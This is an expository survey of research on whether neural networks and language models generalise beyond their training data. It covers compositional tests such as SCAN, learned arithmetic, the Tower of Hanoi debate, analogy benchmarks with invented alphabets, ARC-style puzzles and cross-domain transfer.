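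Suppose, for example, that there are 99 training points, each with 100 independent measurements. On any one measurement, a new point has a 2% chance of being the highest or lowest of the 100 points, which would put it outside the hull of the training data. The chance that this happens on at least one measurement is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. More training data lowers the chance, but far too slowly. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number needed for a new point to be likely to fall inside the hull is roughly 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 11 trillion when d is 100.

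The same is true of real photographs. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 features that a trained network computes for each ImageNet photograph and picked some of them at random. With 10 features, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. Image networks still classify new photographs well, so being outside the hull does not predict failure. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that data of this kind require extrapolation even when the training and test examples come from the same source.

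This refutes the simple claim that networks can only interpolate, but not Chollet's version, which is about interpolation along a curved manifold. Suppose all the data lie on a circle. A new point on the circle is always outside the hull of the others, because the straight lines between them cut inside the curve, but it may still be very close to a training point on either side. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise describes test images as outside the hull, but only to a limited extent. It is more useful to ask how far an input is from the training data along the manifold, but nobody knows how to measure that for text.

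Language models add another difficulty. Their training data include much of the public web, so a supposedly new test question may have been online for years. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the AIME, a US mathematics competition. People scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests the 2025 problems were easier, but language models did worse on them. One explanation is that the 2024 problems had leaked into the training data.

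Researchers can get around this by training a small network from scratch on data they control, or by giving a full-size model problems whose length or wording they can adjust. They know which inputs are new to the small network, but it may not behave like a large one. When they test a large model, some doubt remains about what was in its training data.

### New combinations: "jump twice"

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about "John loves Mary" into an experiment. Its test, SCAN, requires a network to translate commands into actions, so that "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes "turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk." SCAN has 20,910 commands, built from 13 words.

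The researchers trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, which were then the usual design for machine translation. They held back different groups of commands for testing:

| Commands held back from training | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Those that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Those that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
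| Those that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The networks did well on the random fifth even with far less training data. One trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right. But in the last test, where the training data included "jump" only by itself and "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination, the networks still got "jump twice" wrong.

The network's internal representations suggest why nothing it had learned about running twice carried over to jumping. The similarity between its vectors for "run" and "look" was 0.73, where 1 means they point in the same direction, but the command closest to "jump" scored only 0.15. "Turn left" was easier because the same action also appears in the output for commands such as "walk left". Even in that test, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

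Lake and Baroni conceded that a network that has seen "jump" only by itself may have no evidence that the word works like "walk", so they added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38% with 8 added and 88% with 32. The networks could generalise, but they needed many examples of something a person would treat as a rule. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

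Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), though their errors followed no clear pattern. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported a large improvement from a network built to process grammar and meaning separately. These results made it seem that systematic behaviour required a special architecture.

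In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) solved the "jump" test with a standard transformer by training it with meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small learning tasks to get better at learning. They kept changing what the words in SCAN meant, so the network had to work out the current meanings from examples in its input. It got 0.22% of new combinations with "jump" wrong, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer trained in the ordinary way.

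They also compared the method with people, using an invented language. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue one, and "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle, then a red one. After 14 examples, 25 people got 80.7% of new instructions exactly right. A transformer with 1.4 million parameters, trained on 100,000 tasks with different random grammars, got 82.4%. The similarity is less surprising because the researchers had included typical human errors in the training data at about the human rate. When they took the transformer's most probable answer each time, the best of ten training runs made no mistakes.

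Ordinary training failed to teach the networks systematic behaviour in the 2017 experiment, but the 2023 result shows that the architecture did not rule it out. Lake and Baroni had suggested "learning to learn" as a remedy in the 2017 paper. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar success with combinations of colours and animals.

The meta-trained network still got every command wrong in SCAN's test of longer outputs, and it failed completely on new sentence structures in a second benchmark. Lake and Baroni explain that the method works when the new task resembles tasks the network has practised, even if the particular words are new. A network that has practised learning new verbs can therefore learn another verb, but it has not practised writing longer outputs. Language models get a lot of unplanned practice at learning new words, since web pages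 constantly introduce words and then use them. Preliminary tests in 2023 suggested that this practice had not made GPT-4 fully systematic.

### Learning to add

Chollet uses addition to argue that transformers do not learn exact procedures. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums such as 4357 + 8936 becomes very accurate but still makes mistakes. He thinks it approximates answers by interpolating between sums it has seen, because a transformer is a chain of continuous transformations, which is badly suited to discrete steps such as carrying.

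Experiments on a simpler kind of addition contradict that explanation. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of all possible problems. It memorised them within about 1,000 training steps but did badly on the other half. After nearly a million steps, it got the other half right too. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

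A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network added. It had a single layer and trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with sums that start again at 0 after 112. The network represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is an angle of 270° and 5 is 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. In simplified form, the network gives each possible answer c to a + b the score:

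score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The sum runs over a handful of frequencies k. For the correct answer, every cosine is 1, so no other answer can score higher. Using several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out. For the number next to it, the cosine is 0.998 when k is 1, which is almost as high, but −0.97 when k is 52.

Sines and cosines are continuous functions, so this network does exact, discrete arithmetic with the kind of transformation that Chollet considers unsuitable. It also gave correct answers for thousands of pairs that were not in its training data. However, the experiment does not test longer numbers, because it includes no number above 112.

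How well a transformer adds numbers longer than those it was trained on depends a lot on how it represents position. A code called a position encoding marks where each token is in the text. To add two long numbers, the transformer has to match digits in the same place, such as hundreds with hundreds, but a digit's position in the text doesn't directly show its place in the number. In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues gave each digit a code for its place within its own number. Transformers trained on numbers of up to 20 digits then added 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reached 100 digits, after training on up to 40, but found that success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

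In both cases the researchers had made the digits easier to align. Transformers can therefore learn to add accurately beyond their training examples, contrary to Chollet's claim, though he is right that ordinary training often fails to teach them this.

### Arithmetic in full-size models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several large models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add two random numbers and write only the answer. They used 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model except a version of Gemini that could run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most already made some errors at 20 digits.

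Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's. In the first, the model misaligns the numbers, as if one of them had extra zeros at the end. GPT-5 made fewer errors when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits. In the second, the model carries a 1 when a column adds to 9, or fails to carry when it adds to 10.

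Errors on these borderline carries seem to be independent. About 19% of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 of them. If a model got each one wrong 2% of the time and made no other mistakes, it would get 0.98^19, or 68%, of such sums right. LeCun's argument about compounding errors is weak as a general claim about language models, but it fits this task well.

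Reasoning before answering makes a large difference, as *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found. The test counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right:

| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5 | maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% |
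| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 91.0% | 42.2% |

The effect on multiplication is expected given the limits of a single pass, because long multiplication has many intermediate results, which a model can write down when it reasons. GPT-5 used this ability much better than Gemini.

Models do not simply look up the answers, even when they answer directly. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, on 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. For example, if the correct digit was 6, the model might write 4 but would rarely write 5.

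Earlier studies, summarised by Bolton and colleagues, found that language models represent numbers partly as periodic waves, much as the grokking network did. A wave that repeats every two numbers shows whether a digit is odd or even. Errors like Qwen's could occur if the model keeps that information but loses other information about the digit. The error pattern suggests that at least one language model uses a real but inexact method of calculation. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it doesn't explain how language models in general multiply.

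### The same problem in different words

In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced GSM-Symbolic, which tests whether language models can still solve mathematics problems when the names and numbers change. They turned 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They tested open models with about 2 to 27 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview.

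Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o's average hardly changed. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, accuracy differed by more than 12 percentage points between the best and worst of the 50 sets.

Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. On problems of this type, accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points for the weakest models, and from about 95% to 77% for o1-preview.

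The fall in accuracy shows that these models sometimes reacted to a familiar cue, such as a number after "but", instead of working out what the question asked. It does not show that they never reasoned, since o1-preview still answered most of the altered problems correctly. People can make the same mistake, because the numbers in school problems are usually relevant.

Chollet gives a related example, a riddle that asks how many sisters each of Alice's brothers has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also their sister. He writes that language models usually get the riddle right with the numbers that are common online, but quickly go wrong with others. Developers can correct such failures one at a time, so GSM-Symbolic is more useful, since it can generate new versions of its questions.

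### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute over length concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. A researcher can therefore make the task longer by adding disks, without changing the rules.

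Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, tested models on this puzzle and three others in 2025. Their reasoning models were OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, and a smaller model derived from R1. In most comparisons, each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could use up to 64,000 tokens. Models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better on short problems. Reasoning helped on medium problems, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero on long ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around 8 disks.

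Two findings seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, made three main objections:

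- Long solutions may not fit. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks would need some 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. Some models also stopped early and said that they wanted to keep the answer short.
- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who can be together. With a boat for three, six or more pairs cannot get across.
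- Models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks if they were allowed to write a program that prints the moves. Lawsen admitted that this was based on only a few trials.

The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases, but they pointed out that models also failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. The token limit does not explain most of the Hanoi failures. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, long before the model reached the limit.

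They rejected the use of programs because the solution is well known and probably in the training data, so writing it out shows little about reasoning. This is a fair point about how a model reaches an answer, but it matters less for judging what a trained network can do with tools.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each size ten times. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so no single answer was too long, but the model still began to fail at about 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. The length of the solution was a problem in Hanoi but not in River Crossing, where the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five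 pairs and a boat for three, which have few valid solutions.

### Collapse or accumulated errors?

A sudden fall in accuracy on longer puzzles doesn't by itself show that a model has stopped reasoning, because a constant error rate can produce the same fall. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time and cannot correct mistakes. It will solve 77% of puzzles with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

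*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 on nine puzzles, among them Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on easy versions and then fell sharply, often by more than 50%. The researchers assumed that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, so they took the sharp falls as signs of pattern matching. But they also give the formula for compounding errors, which predicts a sharp fall in the Tower of Hanoi even for a model that follows the right procedure. Their finding that improvement on one puzzle did not carry over to others is better evidence of pattern matching.

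Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed a more detailed explanation. They suggest that a transformer's attention is always slightly inaccurate, and that the inaccuracies add up over a long task until the model picks a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, the accuracy on a task of length c is:

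accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0004, accuracy is 99.8% at length 20, 63% at length 50 and 22% at length 100. Accuracy stays almost flat at first and then drops, although the model works the same way at every length.

Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with about 200,000 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on eight tasks, including list reversal, arithmetic and the Tower of Hanoi. The formula matched most results well, with some deviations and one complete failure. Because it has two adjustable numbers for each task and model, a good fit does not prove that the proposed cause is right, but it does show that a steep fall is not enough to prove that reasoning has collapsed.

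Checking each step helps prevent errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER handled each move separately, calling a language model repeatedly until one answer had a clear lead.

A model that is wrong once in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. If each move is instead decided by a majority vote among five independent attempts, at least three attempts have to be wrong for the move to be wrong, which happens about once in 100 million moves. The chance of completing all million moves without an error is then about 99%.

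MAKER's prompts included the strategy for choosing the next move, so the model had to follow a procedure rather than discover one. Human designers also divided the task into single moves. The result shows that a network can follow a rule for many more steps than in any solution it is likely to have seen, if the system around it keeps each step short and catches errors. It does not show that a model would organise its work this way unprompted.

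### Written reasoning outside the training data

In August 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University asked whether chain of thought is a "mirage" that disappears outside the training data. They trained very small transformers from scratch to change short strings of letters in two ways and write out the steps. One way replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other rotates the string, so ABCD might become BCDA.

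The networks were almost perfect on the kinds of problem they had trained on. Accuracy fell to almost zero when a test needed a sequence of operations that was not in the training data, and it fell sharply when the strings were longer or shorter than those in training. Some networks still wrote plausible steps that led to a wrong answer. A little training on the new type of problem quickly restored accuracy, which suggests that the networks had learned particular types of problem rather than a general method.

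The experiment shows that writing out steps does not make a network general. It is weak evidence about large language models, because the networks tested were trained on only a few operations on short strings. Lake and Baroni's transformer was also small, but it was trained on 100,000 different grammars and learned to use new words correctly. The variety of the training data could therefore explain much of the difference in results, as it did for the transformers that learned regression.

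### Which differences still cause failures

Length causes the most consistent failures. They appear in networks trained from scratch and in models as recent as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and they are worst when a model has to produce a long, exact answer without tools or checks. Reasoning, code and voting reduce them, so large models often seem to fail because they execute a procedure unreliably, not because they lack it. Such errors still matter for an agent that works for days, because real tasks rarely have a simple way to check every step.

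New combinations of familiar elements are less of an obstacle for deep learning than they seemed in 2017, at least when training includes practice at combining things. In the GSM-Symbolic comparison, changing the names and numbers in math problems had little effect on the best model, but adding irrelevant details misled even o1-preview. Those results are for models from 2024 and are a poor guide to current ones.

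The evidence is most divided on how well models handle new rules. Alaswad and colleagues saw language models make illegal moves and lose track of the state of play in the game FLUX. But GPT-6 Astra did very well on the equally unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

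## Analogy: carrying a pattern from one domain to another

People use analogies to apply what they know about one situation to another that looks different. A teacher who compares electric current to water in a pipe expects students to reuse what they know about pressure and flow. Analogy is a hard case for the view that networks only interpolate, because the two situations may have almost nothing in common except how their parts are related.

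### How an analogy works

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Gentner divided knowledge of a situation into objects, attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow". A relation connects two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation connects other relations, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve".

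The analogy "the atom is like the solar system" pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with an electron. People then drop the attributes, try to keep the relations, and prefer relations that belong to a connected system:

| Solar system | Does it carry over to the atom? |
|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | No, because it is an attribute |
| The sun attracts the planet | Yes |
| The planet revolves around the sun | Yes |
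| The sun is more massive than the planet | Yes |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | No, although it is a relation |

People carry over mass because it helps explain the motion, and leave out heat because temperature plays no part in it. The same force acts on the sun and the planet, so the lighter planet accelerates more and circles the sun. If the planet were heavier, the sun would revolve around it.

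The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a miniature version of analogy that uses strings of letters. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? No answer is strictly correct, but most people say ijl, because they see the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". Someone who simply replaced the last letter with d would say ijd. For iijjkk, people have to treat each pair as one object to get iijjll.

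Psychologists use analogy problems to measure fluid intelligence, which Chollet thinks base language models lack. A system without fluid intelligence would need fresh training in every new field. The letter rule also contains a variable in Marcus's sense, because "the last letter" can refer to any letter.

People are an imperfect standard, however. Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) describes experiments in which people failed to think of a helpful earlier case even though they remembered it. They mostly recalled cases with similar surface features, though other researchers later disputed these findings. Most tests of language models only require completing an analogy that someone else has set up, which is easier than thinking of one.

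### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on four kinds of analogy without training it on any of them. They compared it with groups of people, including students at the University of California, Los Angeles:

- Digit matrices (40 people): fill the empty cell in a three-by-three grid. If the rows are 2 5 6, 5 6 2 and 6 2 ?, the answer is 5, because every row has the same three digits.
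- Letter strings (57 people): problems like Hofstadter's.
- Verbal analogies (57 people): problems such as "hot is to cold as tall is to what?", with a choice of answers.
- Stories (54 people): decide which of two stories has the same causal structure as a third.

GPT-3 did better than the average student on the matrices and letter strings. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.88 times the students' on matrices and 1.76 times on letter strings. If the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right about 65% of the time on matrices and 64% on letter strings. But at least one student solved every matrix, and people did better on average than GPT-3 at the stories.

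The researchers had invented the digit matrices for the study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers. GPT-3 and the students also tended to make more errors on the same types of problem, such as matrices that combined several different rules. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the matrix results with the open model Mixtral-8x7B in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

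A network trained to predict text had therefore learned to complete new analogies. But the problems used digits and the ordinary alphabet, which appear in order very often in the training data. Critics wanted to know how the network would perform if the symbols were in an unfamiliar order.

### Invented alphabets

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced "counterfactual tasks", which keep a procedure but change an assumption that usually goes with it. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine. A model that has learned a general method for addition should get both right.

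In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) applied this idea to three of the earlier tests. For the letter strings, they reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced letters with symbols, and showed the new order in the prompt. For the matrices, they moved the empty cell away from the bottom right corner. They recruited several hundred people online and had the models answer without written reasoning.

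| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, all alphabets | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| Digit matrices, usual layout | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrices, empty cell moved | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Stories, correct answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, correct answer listed second | 78% | 72% |

On the simplest letter strings, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got much worse as the alphabet became less familiar. People and models both did poorly on harder problems, such as those that also reversed the order of the letters. With one such complication, people were right 36% of the time and GPT-4 27%.

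The stories test higher-order relations directly. In one, a mule thinks some pears are rotten, wants to check, cannot reach them and is disappointed. The two possible answers are stories about a girl and some records. In the matching story, she thinks the records are bad, wants to check and cannot afford them. In the other, she wants the records, cannot afford them and then decides they are probably boring. Only the matching story has the same causal relations as the mule's. GPT-4's preference for the answer listed first suggests that something besides those relations affected its choice, though the test had only 18 stories.

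These results show that GPT-4's success depended on details that should not matter. It did worse when the empty cell was moved, even though it could correctly say where the gap was, perhaps because a gap at the end is easier for a model trained to continue text. The results do not show that GPT-4 had no ability to reason by analogy, since it beat people on the usual matrices.

### Was the obstacle counting?

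Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to an earlier round of this criticism. They argued that GPT-4 failed with invented alphabets because it could not count positions in a list, and they tested this by letting it write and run code. One scrambled alphabet in their 2024 preprint begins with the letters xylkwbfzt.

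GPT-4 had to work out what kwbf should change to if qahv changes to qahm, using an alphabet in a different order from the usual one. It wrote code to look up the positions of the letters. Counting from zero, q, a, h and v are at positions 12 to 15, and m is at 17, so GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves two places. It applied the same change to f, at position 6, and got t, at position 8. Its answer, kwbt, was correct.

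When GPT-4 could run code, it did about as well as people. Without code, GPT-4 scored 21.7%, and the version that could run code scored 22.5% when the researchers told it not to. Letting GPT-4 reason in words helped less than code did. The first new alphabet was already online, but results with a second one were nearly the same, so GPT-4 had not simply memorised the answers.

Lewis and Mitchell objected that solving such a problem only requires understanding what "next" means in the new alphabet, not knowing that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 seemed to understand this, since it was right every time they asked it for the next letter. But Webb and colleagues found that GPT-4 could identify the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time.

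The two checks measure different steps. A system must recognise a relation before it can carry it to another domain. To name the next letter, GPT-4 only had to apply a relation that the question supplied. To solve the analogy, it first had to recognise the relation between v and m, and it had trouble doing so. Webb and colleagues are therefore probably right that counting was a large part of the problem with the letters, but their explanation does not cover the moved cell in the matrices.

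They also point out that turning strange letters into familiar numbers is something like an analogy. Lewis and Mitchell think this conversion defeats the purpose of letter strings, which Hofstadter designed to avoid arithmetic. This is partly the earlier disagreement about what to test. GPT-4 could do the task reliably with a code interpreter but not when answering directly.

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, repeated the scrambled-alphabet test with newer models, using 1,200 problems for each:

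| Model | Steps of one letter | Steps of two letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People scored 51.5% on the two-letter problems in the earlier study. Four of the five models now beat that, so an invented alphabet is no longer a general obstacle for language models. Some of the problems have been online since 2023, which may have helped the models, but that would not explain why GLM-5.3 did so much worse than the others.

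Some of the remaining errors may be valid analogies that follow a different rule from the intended one. Suppose xklyw changes to xylkw. The intended rule is to sort the letters by the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For hrqaj, sorting gives jrqah and swapping gives haqrj. In the preprint, GPT-4 got all ten problems wrong in a group that required repairing a sequence with two-letter steps, but each of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 3% on the same type of problem. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answers, so a low score could mean that a model found a different rule.

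### Right answers and intended rules

A model can also get the right answer from a rule nobody intended. Researchers have studied this with puzzles based on Chollet's ARC, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced simpler puzzles, each built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

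In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the new grid and the rule in words, then judged whether each rule captured the intended concept. With the grids written as numbers, o3 got 77% right at its best setting, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures.

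About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The gap is somewhat uncertain because the researchers could not classify 19% of the human rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by the number representing each colour, and removed the first two. This rule worked on the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

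In Gentner's terms, Gemini used an attribute where it should have used a relation. The numbers for the colours are arbitrary, so a rule that depends on them may fail if someone renumbers the colours. But a model given numbers is more likely to use them than a person looking at a picture, and nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would take the same shortcuts. The researchers reply that this objection does not support the earlier claim that high scores on numbered grids show humanlike abstraction.

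When the models saw the grids as images, accuracy instead understated how well they grasped the rules. Even with code to help it, o3 produced the right grid only 29% of the time but stated the intended rule 40% of the time, so it often understood the pattern but failed to draw the result.

A system that understands a rule should also be able to use it in several ways. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested this with five tasks for each ARC puzzle. The model had to write the rule as a program, decide whether new examples followed it, make up an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

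Much of that drop comes from requiring a solver to pass all five tasks. A solver with a 90% chance on each of five independent tasks would pass them all only 59% of the time. The study also has no human scores for the five tasks, and most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, so the results cannot show that people would do better. The models contradicted rules they had correctly written as programs, which the researchers emphasise. But a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer, so the contradictions show only that the models made mistakes with rules they could state. People also make such mistakes, for example with grammar rules.

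*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about reliability because it tested each rule on ten new grids. The researchers generated 1,600 puzzles and checked them by hand. The best open model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of puzzles but all ten on only 23%. Its average accuracy was 63%, so if its errors had been spread randomly across the grids, it would have solved all ten on only about 1% of puzzles. The model therefore seems to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial one, or none, for many others.

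The number of examples had a large effect. The researchers trained a small network with 18 million parameters from scratch on three examples of each puzzle, and it fully solved 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it fully solved 58%, more than any of the large models solved with three. This fits Chollet's complaint that networks need too many examples, but it also shows that the network could represent the rules.

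### What happens inside the network

Mondorf and colleagues also compared how Qwen3.5-27B represented different puzzles. In its later layers, puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, tended to have similar representations even when the grids looked different. A randomly chosen puzzle's representation was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of one with a different operation 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Controlling for visual similarity lowered this only to 72%. The model grouped puzzles less strongly by the broader concepts, such as "inside and outside".

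*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) reports a similar result for stories. Analogous stories became easier to tell from others in the middle layers of language models, and the models succeeded more often when their representations of the two stories lined up, even if the stories shared few words. Both findings are correlations, so they do not prove that the models use these representations to answer.

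*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that reasoning in neural networks depends on symbolic mechanisms that develop during training. If so, Marcus would be right that abstract reasoning needs something like symbols, but wrong that designers have to supply them.

### Does training in one field help in another?

In a broader kind of transfer, practice in one field would improve performance in another. Amodei's argument for scaling relies on this. Researchers have tested for such transfer by training a model with reinforcement learning in one field and measuring its performance in others.

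| Study | What helped | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| *When Domains Interact* | Training in any of four fields raised mathematics scores by about 20 points | Logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on those same tasks |
| *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning* | Mathematics, code and science gained from training in other fields | Logic, simulation and tables gained little |
| *Can One Domain Help Others?* | Mathematics training improved puzzle-solving | Mathematics training often made coding worse |
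| *REASONING GYM* | Training on games improved algebra by 21.8% | The model remained poor at the games themselves |

The gains in mathematics could have a simpler explanation than transfer. *When Domains Interact* (2026) used a Qwen model, and Shao and colleagues had already improved another Qwen model's mathematics with random rewards. Training on science or puzzles may likewise have made the model better at using mathematics it already knew. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) supports this explanation, since the fields that gained least were the ones covered less in the original training text.

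Some effects may depend more on the format of answers than on reasoning. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that code training helped models that had already learned to follow instructions, but could make other models' answers so rigid in format that the grading program could not read them. The algebra result in *REASONING GYM* (2025) is harder to explain this way, because training on logic also improved performance on graph problems by 9.1%. The researchers attribute such gains to shared skills, including working within constraints.

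Models' written reasoning is also similar in mathematics and code. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) labelled the steps in this reasoning and compared how often each type occurred in different fields. On its measure of difference, where zero means identical, mathematics and code were 0.18 apart, while code and tasks that depend on factual knowledge were 0.69 apart. Larger models did not generalise better across fields. So far, there is much weaker evidence for transfer between distant fields than between related ones.

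### What would count as transfer

Many textbooks compare the atom to the solar system, so a language model that explains the comparison well may only be repeating them. Removing every such comparison from a large model's training text is impractical, so a fair test needs at least one domain invented after the model was trained.

The relation's application to these particular objects has to be new, but requiring the relation itself to be new would be too strict, because an analogy always reuses a relation. A person who solves a letter-string problem in an unfamiliar alphabet, for example, already knows what "next" means.

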